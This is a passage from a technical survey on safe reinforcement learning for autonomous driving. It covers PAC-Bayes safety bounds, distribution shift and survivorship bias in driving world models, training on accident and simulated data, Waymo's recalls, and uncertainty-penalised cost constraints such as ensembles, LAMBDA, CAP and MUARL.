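Retraining the model addresses the cause more directly. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* recommends collecting more real data whenever the learned model is inaccurate and the policy exploits it. For a car, this can mean performing the manoeuvre whose danger the model underestimated. The pessimistic correction in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also depends on unsafe experience, because its safety margin grows only when the cost of a real episode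 exceeds the limit. Assigning costs to near misses would provide earlier evidence of danger, if near misses are a good guide to collisions.

### Guarantees based on sampled environments

Another approach is to test policies in a sample of environments and calculate how much worse they could do in new ones. This does not require an accurate world model. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) develops such a method for robots. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" because the guarantee has a small probability of failing and bounds the cost without giving its exact value. SafeDrive Dreamer, the system tested in simulation and on a real vehicle, also uses a PAC-Bayesian bound.

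The method works with a distribution over policies instead of a single policy. The designer fixes a starting distribution $P_0$, called the prior, then samples $N$ environments and uses them to choose an improved distribution $P$, the posterior. If the cost in each environment is between 0 and 1, a standard form of the bound is

$$C_{\mathcal D}(P) \le C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

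Here $C_S(P)$ is the average cost in the sampled environments, and $C_{\mathcal D}(P)$ is the expected cost in new environments from the same source $\mathcal D$. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The KL term adds a larger margin when the posterior is far from the prior, because the policies may then have adapted to the sampled environments.

Suppose the policies fail in 10 percent of 1,000 sampled environments, the KL term is 5 and $\delta$ is 0.01. The margin is 8.3 percentage points, so the expected failure rate in new environments is at most 18.3 percent. With this form of the bound, making the margin ten times smaller takes roughly 100 times as many environments. Other forms are tighter when failures are rare.

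*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2022) applied the method to a four-legged robot that navigates rooms using a colour camera. The robot has no world model. One policy steers the robot toward the goal, and a backup policy steers it away from obstacles. A safety critic, which learns from near misses as well as collisions, switches control to the backup policy when it predicts that the proposed action would make a collision unavoidable.

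Training and testing had three stages:

1. In the Sim stage, the policies learned in a wide variety of simulated rooms with random furniture. This produced the prior.
2. In the Lab stage, they practised in more realistic simulated rooms, with the backup policy intervening when necessary. This produced the posterior and the bound.
3. In the Real stage, the robot ran three times in each of ten real indoor spaces, with a new policy drawn from the posterior each time.

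The method gave lower bounds of 70 to 90 percent on expected performance and safety in unseen environments. The safety bound averages the worst moment from each environment, so a robot cannot offset a collision in one room by moving carefully through the rest of it. Hsu and colleagues report that combining the backup policy with PAC-Bayes improved the bounds by 40 percent.

Even the best of these guarantees is far too weak for driving. A policy that is safe in at least 90 percent of environments could fail in 10 percent, which is 20 times the left-turn limit. The real tests also had only 30 runs, too few to reliably distinguish a safety rate of 90 percent from one of 95 percent.

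The more basic problem is the assumption that new environments come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Hsu and colleagues assume this of the Lab rooms and the real rooms, and they compare the Lab stage to testing autonomous cars on a track. But a test track is not a random sample of public roads. Engineers stage some emergencies far more often than they occur in traffic and fail to anticipate others. Simulated junctions are also unrepresentative if the simulated drivers brake more readily than real drivers.

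Sampling real environments removes the gap between simulation and reality for the places and period sampled. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models* (2021) uses a generative model to construct the prior, then calculates the bound from real-world data. A poor generative model can therefore loosen the bound but cannot make it false. Engineers could similarly use a world model to develop candidate driving policies, then test them on a separate sample of real traffic. Those tests would still expose people to the policies' mistakes unless someone could intervene in time.

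Even a bound from a real sample of junctions in one city does not cover a city where motorcycles ride between lanes, or the same city after electric scooters arrive. If one junction in 200 has a kind of traffic that was missing from the sample, and the car collides at all of them, those junctions alone use up the whole limit of 0.005. The car can also change the traffic around it. Drivers who learn that autonomous cars always yield may start to cut in front of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes a similar problem in economics, where a policy based on a model can fail because people adapt to the policy.

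Newer methods calculate bounds for the current situation instead of an average over environments. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) bounds the expected cost and the probability of a violation for each short plan, given what the robot currently observes. Such a bound suits a junction better than an average over a whole city. But the planner calculates each bound from simulated samples, so an error in its model of the van's behaviour can still make the bound wrong.

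A failed guarantee can still warn that conditions have changed. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) treats results worse than the bound as evidence that a robot has left the conditions it was trained for. In tests with a grasping robot and a drone avoiding obstacles, the method detected such changes within a handful of trials. With a bound on a car's collisions, detection would take many more trials, and the car would have to collide to provide the evidence.

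## Rare and unfamiliar traffic, and training on dangerous events

A safety guarantee calculated from one sample of roads may not hold on roads unlike that sample, and a world model's estimate of danger may also be unreliable there. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and the situations where the model is used. One popular remedy is to add dangerous events to the training data, but whether this works depends on what makes the traffic unfamiliar.

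### Rare events, new combinations and changed surroundings

Some events are rare but of a familiar kind, such as a van running a red light. The recordings contain plenty of vans and red lights but few examples of this event, so more examples would help. If a van runs the light on average once in 100,000 junction crossings, there is a 37 percent chance that 100,000 recorded crossings contain no example of it.

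Other situations combine familiar things in a new way. A car towed by a lorry looks like any other car, but it goes where the lorry pulls it. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions that Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, issued an earlier recall because its software could mispredict how a towed vehicle would move. Extra footage of cars and lorries driving separately would not teach a model how the two move together.

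A change in the whole environment affects many predictions at once. On the first snowy day of winter, or in a city where drivers leave smaller gaps, the model can be wrong about every vehicle in view, even if they are all driving normally by local standards. Qu and colleagues tested VLM-SAFE on a mild example, a change in traffic density. Collision footage helps little with this problem, because the model mainly needs examples of ordinary driving in the new environment.

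### Why recordings lack bad endings

Driving datasets contain few collisions, partly because collisions are rare. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a paper from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, adds that the drivers and safety operators who record the data prevent most collisions. The dangerous situations they record almost always end safely, so a world model trained on these recordings learns what follows danger almost entirely from cases that turned out well. The paper calls this survivorship bias.

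Suppose drivers begin a left turn ahead of a van 1,000 times. In 900 cases, the van slows down and the car completes the turn. In the other 100, the van keeps its speed, and the turning driver notices and stops in 99 of them. The recordings then contain 901 turns in which the car kept going, with one collision, a rate of 0.11 percent. A policy that always kept going would collide in 10 percent of cases. A world model that matched the recorded rate would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of 90. Recording another million turns by equally careful drivers would not correct this error.

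In principle, the model could use the same clue as the drivers, the van's failure to slow down. But it would have only one example of what happens when neither vehicle gives way.

*AD-R1* (2025) had described the same optimistic bias a year earlier. A world model might generate a video in which a pedestrian disappeared when the given path led straight into them, or turn grass into asphalt when the path led onto a lawn. The supplement to *AD-R1* (Yan, 2026) describes a benchmark for such errors, with 450 driving clips and an unsafe three-second path for each.

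### Predictions from the moments before 100 collisions

The Wisconsin researchers measured the bias in Vista and GEM, two video diffusion models that generate camera footage from a starting image and a path for the car. They selected 100 dashcam videos of real accidents involving the car with the camera, and started the predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before each collision. Each model received one image and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. It generated 25 frames, covering about four seconds. People who could not see which model had produced a video judged whether it showed a collision.

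Every real clip ended in a collision, so an accurate model should generate more collisions as the starting point moves closer to the impact. Collision recall, the share of generated videos with a collision, did rise, but it stayed low for Vista and GEM at all four starting points. The table gives recall for videos starting half a second before impact, along with false collisions in clips of uneventful driving from the accident dataset, MM-AU, and from nuScenes, a dataset of routine city driving. The researchers trained the neutral world model themselves, partly on accident videos.

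| Model | Collision recall, 0.5 s before impact | False collisions, MM-AU | False collisions, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | 1% or less |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | 1% or less |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | 1% or less |

In the most common failure of Vista and GEM, the car in the video did not follow the input path, for example because it stopped. In another, the gap between the car and the other vehicle never closed because both moved at the same speed or the scene froze. These two failures accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes. In other videos, the other road user changed course or vanished. When a van crossed the car's path, the van disappeared in Vista's video, and the car stopped in GEM's.

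A world model's prediction is especially harmful in planning when it departs from the chosen path. If the planner needs the outcome of continuing but the model predicts the outcome of stopping, both actions get the same predicted cost, and no Lagrange multiplier can correct this error.

Measures of video quality miss this problem, because a video of a vanishing van can look realistic frame by frame. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* argues more generally that standard metrics do not directly test whether a world model can predict the safety of actions the car did not take. Its MetaDrive benchmark therefore records short-term safety outcomes for different paths and speeds a planner could have chosen from the same state.

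Half a second before impact is too late to avoid most collisions. At 50 km/h, a car half a second from a stationary obstacle is 7 metres away. Even if it immediately braked at 5 metres per second squared, it would hit the obstacle at 40 km/h. Two seconds away, it is 28 metres from the obstacle and needs 19 metres to stop. The shortest window is a good test of whether a model can generate a collision, but a planner depends more on the earlier ones.

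Each model also generated only one video per starting point, so the test cannot show whether generating more would reveal the collisions Vista missed. If every scene had a 9 percent chance of producing a collision in Vista's videos, 50 videos of the same scene would almost certainly include one, and the average predicted cost of 0.09 would be well above the left-turn limit of 0.005. If Vista always misses the collision in 91 of the 100 scenes, more videos of those scenes would not help. Even in the first case, safe driving would also exceed the limit, because Vista generates false collisions in 2 percent of safe clips.

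### Training on real accidents

The neutral world model starts from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. The researchers trained it on 7,700 clips from nuScenes and 7,939 from MM-AU, of which 6,194 contain a crash. Most driving is straight, so they repeated clips of turns five times. After this, crash clips made up 41 percent of the training samples. The accident videos don't include measurements of the car's position, so the researchers used software to estimate each car's path from the images.

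They also changed the loss. The usual loss for a video diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from compressed video, counts errors equally across the whole frame. Each compressed frame has 40 by 64 cells, so a pedestrian who covers 8 of them occupies only 0.3 percent of it. The new loss gives extra weight to cells that contain other road users:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[w_s \sum_i \big(1 + \bar A_i\big)\big(\hat z_i - z_i\big)^2\Big]$$

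Here $z_i$ is one number in the compressed video, $\hat z_i$ is the model's estimate of it, and $w_s$ depends on the noise level. To calculate the extra weight $\bar A_i$, the software draws boxes around the road users, compresses the drawing like a video, and measures how much each number differs from its value for an empty drawing. It squares these differences and rescales them over the whole clip.

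The printed formula for the rescaling makes the extra weight quite small. If a pedestrian covers 8 cells in all 25 frames and the differences are equal, $\bar A_i$ is $1/\sqrt{200}$, so errors there count 7 percent more. For a nearby lorry that covers 800 cells, they count 0.7 percent more. The loss therefore gives more weight to errors on small road users, and the researchers found that it helped most with pedestrians. But they tested it by specifying how other road users should move and checking whether the video matched. This doesn't show how much the loss improves collision recall, for which the accident videos probably matter more.

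The model showed a collision in 86 of 100 accident scenes, but in only 4 of 50 uneventful clips from the accident dataset. This suggests that training on so many crashes did not teach it to predict them everywhere, and that it responds to the movement of traffic and not just to the look of dashcam footage.

Even a low false-collision rate is a problem for a cost limit. Suppose one moment in 10,000 is half a second before a collision. In a million moments, the model would detect 86 of the 100 real collisions, but a false-collision rate of 1 percent would add about 10,000 predicted collisions that never happen. Fewer than one in 100 predicted collisions would be real. Tests on 100 ordinary clips are far too small to show whether the rate is low enough for driving.

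The recall test also favours the neutral world model. The 100 accident scenes were not in its training data, but they came from the same dataset. The path given to each model may also contain evidence of the crash. The neutral world model receives the path as four positions, about 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 seconds after the starting image. In the half-second test, all four come after the impact. An abrupt stop in the path could therefore indicate a collision, and the model had thousands of crash clips from which to learn this connection. The researchers smoothed the paths, which weakens the clue but may not remove it. A planner's candidate paths would not contain this clue.

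### Choosing between two paths

Two further tests used data from outside the accident dataset, and asked whether better predictions lead to better choices. The researchers scored each generated video with a single reward:

$$R = S \cdot \frac{5T + 5P + 2C}{12}$$

$T$, $P$ and $C$ are scores from 0 to 1 for safety margin, suitable progress and comfort. $S$ is 1 unless the car comes within half a metre of another road user. If that happens $t$ seconds into the four-second video, $S$ is $t/8$, so near contact after two seconds cuts the score to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The reward penalises near contact heavily, but the system has no CMDP or cost limit.

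For the first test, the researchers chose 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two driving policies proposed very different paths. In each scene, one path scored above 0.9 on NAVSIM's official scale from 0 to 1, and the other scored below 0.2. Choosing the path with the higher reward gave an average score of 0.637 with Vista's videos and 0.783 with the neutral world model's. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959.

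These averages imply that the neutral world model led to the better path in roughly 77 to 82 percent of scenes, and Vista in roughly 58 to 66 percent, not much better than the 50 percent expected by chance. The neutral model still led to the failing path in about one scene in five, even though one path was always good and the other was much worse.

The second test used a research van in Fitchburg, Wisconsin. In six trials, a safety operator drove towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart that a person pulled across the van's path. Some trials had snow, and in some the dummy emerged from behind a parked vehicle. The researchers selected ten moments from each trial, five before and five after the dummy began to cross. At each moment, the software compared continuing with braking, and the operator's choice counted as correct.

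| Model | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Neutral world model | 90% | 100% |

The neutral world model's three errors all led to braking just before the dummy began to cross, which is much safer than driving on. The model was not trained on footage from this van, so the result is good evidence that its predictions transfer to a new camera and place. However, the 60 moments came from only six drives, the van moved at no more than about 4 metres per second, and the dummy was already visible in the second half of each trial. The test did not measure whether the model can anticipate a pedestrian who is still hidden.

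The software analysed recordings and never controlled the van. Generating one video took 23 seconds on a single graphics processor. Even at 4 metres per second, the van would travel 92 metres in that time. Faster generation might solve this problem. The model also uses only a front camera, so it cannot predict a collision with a vehicle approaching from the side until that vehicle comes into view.

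### When the task changes

Accident videos supply rare events, but when the whole task changes, both the world model and the policy can become unreliable. In *AdaWM*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied which of the two to update. They pretrained a Dreamer-style system on right turns in moderate CARLA traffic, where it completed 68 percent of drives without a collision. On left turns in the same town with the same amount of traffic, it completed only 28 percent.

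A world model trained on right turns can fail on left turns because the car must cross oncoming traffic, whose movements relative to the car were not in its training. The policy can fail even when the predictions are accurate, because it learned actions for right turns. In an initial experiment on left turns, training only the world model restored performance faster than training only the policy or alternating between the two.

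AdaWM repeats this comparison throughout fine-tuning, the additional training on the new task. It updates the world model when

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, \hat P) > C \cdot D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_t, \pi_0)$$

and otherwise updates the policy. The left side is the total variation distance between the pretrained model's transition probabilities $P$ and those of the new task, $\hat P$. The right side measures how far the current policy $\pi_t$ has moved from the pretrained policy $\pi_0$, multiplied by a constant $C$. With $C$ at 5 and distances of 0.30 and 0.05, AdaWM updates the world model, because 0.30 is greater than 0.25. If the first distance then falls to 0.20, AdaWM updates the policy next.

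The rule comes from a bound on how much performance can fall, which depends on the model's errors and on how unsuitable the policy is for the new task. Measuring unsuitability would require knowing the best new policy in advance, so the algorithm measures how much the policy has changed instead, although a policy can change a lot and still be unsuitable.

To save time, AdaWM keeps most of the pretrained weights fixed and adjusts only how it combines them. Pretraining took 12 hours on one graphics processor and fine-tuning took one hour. The share of drives that reached the goal without a collision was:

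| Training on the new task | Roundabout | Right turn, dense traffic, new town | Left turn, moderate traffic | Left turn, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 32% | 28% | 35% |
| Policy only | 72% | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| World model only | 60% | 48% | 68% | 63% |
| Alternating | 52% | 50% | 60% | 58% |
| AdaWM | 82% | 66% | 72% | 70% |

Training only the policy worked better than training only the world model on the roundabout and the right turn, but worse on both left turns. This supports the idea that the way a task changes affects whether the policy or the world model fails. AdaWM did best on all four tasks, though on two of them it led the better single-part method by only 3 to 4 percentage points. The paper also compares AdaWM with VAD and UniAD, two driving systems trained by supervised learning, which completed between 4 and 15 percent of the new tasks. Neither was fine-tuned,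 so this comparison mostly shows that practice on a new task helps.

AdaWM worked reasonably well with $C$ between 2 and 50, but with $C$ at 0.5 it completed only 52 percent of dense left turns. The paper attributes this to too few world model updates. However, a small $C$ makes the rule update the world model more often, so too few policy updates are a more likely cause.

AdaWM includes safety in its reward, along with comfort, driving time, speed and distance from the planned route, rather than using a CMDP. In a constrained system, the cost head and cost critic could also become unreliable, and AdaWM's rule does not check them. Suppose a new city has many electric scooters and the cost head assigns no cost to hitting one. Correcting the predicted movement of scooters would not raise the predicted cost.

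Fine-tuning also has to happen in the new environment, where the system initially performs worst. After fine-tuning, AdaWM still failed in 30 percent of dense left turns. Doing this with a real car would require a safe fallback or a simulator that already reproduces the change.

### Adding mistakes, risky actions and altered scenes

Accident videos are scarce, and nobody can choose what happens in them. A simulator can produce as many driving mistakes as the designer wants, but its images look artificial. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) trained a video diffusion model on real driving (about 4 million clips from OpenDV and 85,000 from NAVSIM) and simulated driving (88,000 clips from CARLA). In some of the CARLA clips, a careful rule-based policy drove the car. In others, software chose the steering and speed at random, so the car left the road or hit things.

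CARLA supplied only about 2 percent of the clips, but those clips improved the model's ability to follow a given path. On real footage from Waymo's public dataset, the measured difference between the given path and the path in the video was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without CARLA data and 0.86 for the full model. The real videos scored 0.58, so that much of the difference comes from the measurement itself.

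A second network, Video2Reward, converts each generated video into a reward. It learned from CARLA's infraction score, which penalises collisions and driving too slowly, among other things. Yang, Chitta and colleagues used this reward to choose between two policies' paths in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded:

| How the path was chosen | Driving score out of 100 |
|---|---|
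| Always the first policy | 47.7 |
| Always the second policy | 47.2 |
| Vista | 59.2 |
| Average of the two paths | 66.8 |
| ReSim without CARLA data | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Always the better path | 94.2 |

CARLA data account for 4.4 points of ReSim's 14.9-point lead over Vista, so other changes to the training contributed more. Averaging the two paths did better than using Vista to choose between them. The neutral world model led Vista by 14.6 points on the same scale in its own NAVSIM test, but the scenes, policies and reward were different, so the two results do not show whether it or ReSim is better.

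ReSim's random driving mainly covers mistakes by the car itself. The other vehicles in CARLA follow programmed rules, and examples of the car driving off the road teach the model little about another driver running a red light. Real accident videos include other people's mistakes, so they complement the simulated data well.

RaWMPC trains its world model on risky actions so that the model learns their consequences before the planner evaluates them. In *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Sun and colleagues (2026) report better results than earlier methods in both familiar and unfamiliar situations, without using expert driving demonstrations. Training on risky actions is well suited to correcting model exploitation, because a planner searches among many actions that a careful driver would never take.

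World Engine instead generates hazardous variations of recorded scenes for further training. A recording in which the van gave way could become a scene in which it keeps its speed. The road layout stays realistic, but the result of the training depends on whether the new behaviour is plausible. If vans in the altered scenes swerve towards the car far more often than real ones do, the policy may learn to avoid junctions altogether.

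The neutral world model can also alter recordings in this way. The researchers used another program to generate dangerous movements for vehicles and pedestrians in 158 nuScenes scenes, then used the model to produce videos of them. For each extra metre of sideways movement in the instructions, vehicles in the videos moved about 0.96 metres further sideways and pedestrians about 0.84. The model followed the instructions closely, but this test doesn't show whether a real driver would ever move like that.

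The neutral world model, AdaWM and ReSim all combine safety with other goals in one score rather than using a CMDP. RaWMPC focuses on risk, but this alone does not imply a CMDP, because a planner can prefer the less risky of two actions without limiting expected total cost. The results for these systems therefore suggest ways to improve the predictions a constrained system needs, but do not test whether the constraint would hold.

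### Waymo's simulated disasters and real construction zones

Companies also use world models to create events that their cars have rarely or never recorded. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Now Train on Simulated Impossibilities* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes how Waymo generates scenes of tornadoes, flooded junctions and streets on fire to train its cars. By April 2026, Waymo's cars had also driven nearly 200 million miles (about 320 million kilometres) without a human driver.

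A company can simulate a type of hazard and still have cars on the road that handle it badly. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. Nobody was injured. Geo News reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May because they could enter flooded roads with higher speed limits. The incident does not show that generated floods are useless for training, because the public accounts do not say whether the car's software was trained on them.

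In June, Waymo issued a second recall, covering 3,871 cars, because some had driven into freeway construction zones. In *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, Jacobs describes an incident on April 11, five similar ones in Phoenix on April 19, and another on May 18, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving and planned software changes to help the cars recognise construction zones, detect when they were already inside one and respond appropriately.

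Construction zones mostly combine familiar things in new ways. Cones, lorries, signs and lane markings appear in many recordings, but their arrangement varies by site, and the cones can override the painted lanes. Waymo's recall report gives two possible causes of failure: the software might not recognise the zone, or might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. More examples of construction zones could help with recognition, but the priority problem may also require changing how the software weighs one danger against another.

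Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, as the seven cars in the Bay Area illustrate, so their failures are not independent. A calculation that treats every trip as independent can therefore underestimate the chance of many failures in one day.

These incidents are evidence about unusual roads, which a constrained planner would also have to handle. They do not test CMDP planning, because the recall accounts concern Waymo's production software and do not describe a CMDP or a limit on expected total cost.

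### What added hazards leave out

Engineers can add only hazards that someone has recorded or that a generator can produce. Even a short list of scene elements has too many combinations to cover one by one. With 30 kinds of road user or object, 20 road layouts and 10 kinds of weather and lighting, there are 87,000 possible scenes containing two different kinds of road user or object. Ten clips of each scene would require 870,000 clips, about 140 times the number of crash clips used to train the neutral world model. A model does not need an example of every combination if it learns how the elements interact, but tests on selected hazards cannot show that it has learned this.

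Added hazards also show what can happen without showing how often it happens, and a cost limit depends on both. Weighting rare events more heavily inflates the predicted probability of danger, as with the cost head described earlier. If the added crashes resemble the real ones and differ only in frequency, the designer can correct the prediction $\tilde p$ with

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} \cdot \frac{\rho/(1-\rho)}{\tilde\rho/(1-\tilde\rho)}$$

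where $\tilde\rho$ is the share of crashes in the training data, $\rho$ is their share in real driving and $p$ is the corrected probability. Suppose a cost head trains on data with 41 percent crashes, and the real share is one in 10,000. A predicted probability of 50 percent then corresponds to only 0.014 percent. To reach the left-turn limit of 0.5 percent after correction, the original prediction would have to be about 97 percent.

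The correction requires a good estimate of $\rho$ for the place where the car is driving. If $\rho$ is one in 1,000 there but the designer assumes one in 10,000, the corrected probabilities will be almost ten times too low. The estimate has to come from real traffic data rather than generated accidents, and there may be too little data for the rarest events.

More accident footage also cannot reveal what the sensors miss, such as a motorcycle hidden behind a bus. A model can also be wrong in a situation that no one thought to include in training, even when its predicted cost shows no sign of a problem. The car then needs another way to detect unreliable predictions, and an incentive to slow down when it detects one.

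## Acting cautiously when the model is uncertain

A world model can predict a cost near zero in traffic it has never seen, and the prediction looks the same as one based on thousands of examples. A cautious system therefore estimates how much the model knows about each situation and counts any doubt as extra cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\hat c_t + \kappa\,u_t\big)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\hat c_t$ is the predicted cost at step $t$, $u_t$ is an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and $\kappa$ sets how much cost each unit of uncertainty adds. In familiar traffic, $u_t$ is small and the constraint is close to the ordinary one. In unfamiliar traffic, the added cost is larger, so a manoeuvre needs a lower predicted cost to satisfy the constraint.

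### Missing data and random traffic

The penalty is meant for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment. A model cannot predict with certainty whether the next van driver will brake, however many vans it was trained on. The expected cost already includes this randomness, so penalizing it counts the same risk twice and makes the car avoid busy traffic even when the model was trained on plenty of similar traffic. A designer who wants the car to avoid rare but severe outcomes can limit conditional value at risk instead.

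With several models $M$ of the same traffic, the law of total variance separates the two kinds of uncertainty about an outcome $Z$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid M)\big]}_{\text{randomness}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid M]\big)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose five models each estimate the probability that the van will brake. If all five give 50 percent, the variance is 0.25 and all of it comes from randomness. If they give 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, the average is still 50 percent and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.08 of it comes from disagreement between the models, which more recordings of vans at junctions could remove.

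### Five opinions on one left turn

An ensemble directly measures disagreement among several models, which start from different random weights and often train on different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where examples are plentiful and to differ where examples are scarce.

Suppose five models predict collision probabilities of 0.002, 0.003, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.019 for the left turn, where the limit is 0.005. Four of these are low enough to allow the turn. The mean of 0.006 is just over the limit, and the maximum of 0.019 is almost four times the limit. The standard deviation is 0.0065, so adding it with $\kappa$ at 1 gives a penalised cost of 0.0125. With $\kappa$ at 2 the result is 0.019, the same as the maximum. The highest of five numbers cannot be more than two standard deviations above their mean, so the penalised cost with $\kappa$ at 2 is never below the maximum.

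The penalty matters more when the mean alone is within the limit. If the fifth model predicted 0.012 instead, the mean would be 0.0046 and the car would go without the penalty, but any $\kappa$ above about 0.11 would stop it.

Now suppose all five models learned from the same recordings of careful drivers, and all five predict 0.002. The mean and the maximum are both 0.002 and the standard deviation is zero, so the pessimistic estimate is also 0.002 for any $\kappa$, even if the real probability is 0.02. Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal missing data, but it can't reveal survivorship bias when every model learns from plenty of data biased in the same direction.

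### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

Training five large camera-based world models takes a lot of computation. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which trains one recurrent state-space model and derives the others from it. LAMBDA records the average and spread of the network's weights as they change during training. It then draws new sets of weights from a normal distribution with that average and spread, and uses each set as another plausible model.

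LAMBDA draws five models and runs the same policy in each, starting from the same state. It keeps the highest estimate of reward and the highest estimate of cost:

$$\max_\pi \max_{p \in \mathcal P} J_R(\pi, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in \mathcal P} J_C(\pi, p) \le d$$

The set $\mathcal P$ contains the plausible models. For the left turn above, LAMBDA would use a cost of 0.019. Its optimism about reward leads the policy to try actions that might turn out well. The maximum reward and the maximum cost can come from different models, so together they may describe traffic that no single model predicts.

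With a cost limit of 25, LAMBDA was the only method compared that met the limit in all six Safety Gym tasks, although it never learned to push a box to its target. A version that averaged the five models found policies that were less safe and earned less reward. During training, however, LAMBDA accumulated about as much cost as the methods without a world model, so its caution did not make learning much safer. SafeDreamer, which does not estimate model uncertainty, later had far lower costs under a stricter limit, so pessimism was probably not the most important factor in these tasks.

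The method assumes that the true model is among the plausible ones. If none of the five models represents the motorcycle behind the bus, even the highest of their cost estimates does not account for it.

### Letting real costs set κ

The size of the penalty is hard to choose in advance. The conservative and adaptive penalty (CAP), from *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a theoretical answer. If the penalty is at least as large as the harm that the model's errors could hide, any policy that meets the penalised constraint also meets the real one. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper calculates the uncertainty from how often each action appears in the data:

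$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)} \ln \frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}}$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the data contain action $a$ in state $s$, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For a grid of 64 squares with four actions and $\delta = 0.05$, reducing $u$ to 0.1 takes about 8,000 examples of each action in each square. Traffic rarely repeats a state exactly, so the guarantee does not extend to driving. Even in small problems, the theoretical penalty can be so large that no policy passes.

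CAP therefore adjusts $\kappa$ after each real episode:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The rule resembles gradient ascent on the Lagrange multiplier, but $\kappa$ raises the cost estimate itself, while the multiplier weighs cost against reward. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.005 per drive, one collision raises $\kappa$ by $0.995\alpha$ and each safe drive lowers it by $0.005\alpha$, so $\kappa$ takes 199 safe drives to return to its earlier value.

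On 100 random grids, CAP never exceeded the cost limit during training, while every fixed $\kappa$ in the comparison did. A simulated running robot trained with CAP exceeded its speed limit in about 2 of 100 training episodes. Learning from images was harder. In the Car-Racing game, where no skids were allowed, CAP skidded in 93 of 200 episodes, though the average cost had fallen to 0.4 by the end. Fixing $\kappa$ at 10 largely kept the policies from earning reward, and values of 0 and 0.1 often led to violations.

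### One estimate from one network

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of one, which matters when a planner simulates thousands of steps per decision. MUARL, the method in *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a single pass through one network. It uses evidential deep learning, in which the network predicts an outcome and how strong the evidence for it is. In a common form of this technique, one output $\nu$ acts like a count of past examples, and the epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$. The epistemic variance is therefore twice the aleatoric variance when $\nu$ is 0.5 and one-fiftieth of it when $\nu$ is 50.

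MUARL builds on TD-MPC2, the planner described earlier, which already estimates reward somewhat pessimistically. Goh and colleagues explain that TD-MPC2 trains five critics and learns from the lower estimate of two chosen at random. A cautious cost critic would use the higher estimate instead.

MUARL's planner penalises predicted cost and uncertainty separately, with a Lagrange multiplier for each. When the two are added together, a predicted cost of zero can offset high uncertainty. For example, with $\kappa$ at 1 and a limit of 0.005 on the sum, a manoeuvre with a predicted cost of zero and an uncertainty of 0.004 passes, but a separate uncertainty limit of 0.002 would reject it. The drawback is that someone has to choose the second limit, and uncertainty about a latent state has no natural unit such as collisions per turn.

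In a navigation task with a simulated car, MUARL recognised unfamiliar situations much better than ensembles did. In Safety-Gymnasium, it met the cost constraints more often, and with lower total costs, than the model-free and model-based methods it was compared with. These tests do not show how it would perform in traffic. A single network, like an ensemble of five, can also be confidently wrong about a danger that is not apparent from its training data.

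### What two driving systems count as uncertainty

Two systems for driving combine predicted cost and uncertainty into one danger signal:

$$f = \beta\,\hat c + (1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma$$

One is SAGE, from *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, which calls the signal "fear". The other is GTR2L, which Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* to predict how drivers respond to one another. Dividing the signal by $\beta$ gives the general form, with $\kappa = (1-\beta)/\beta$.

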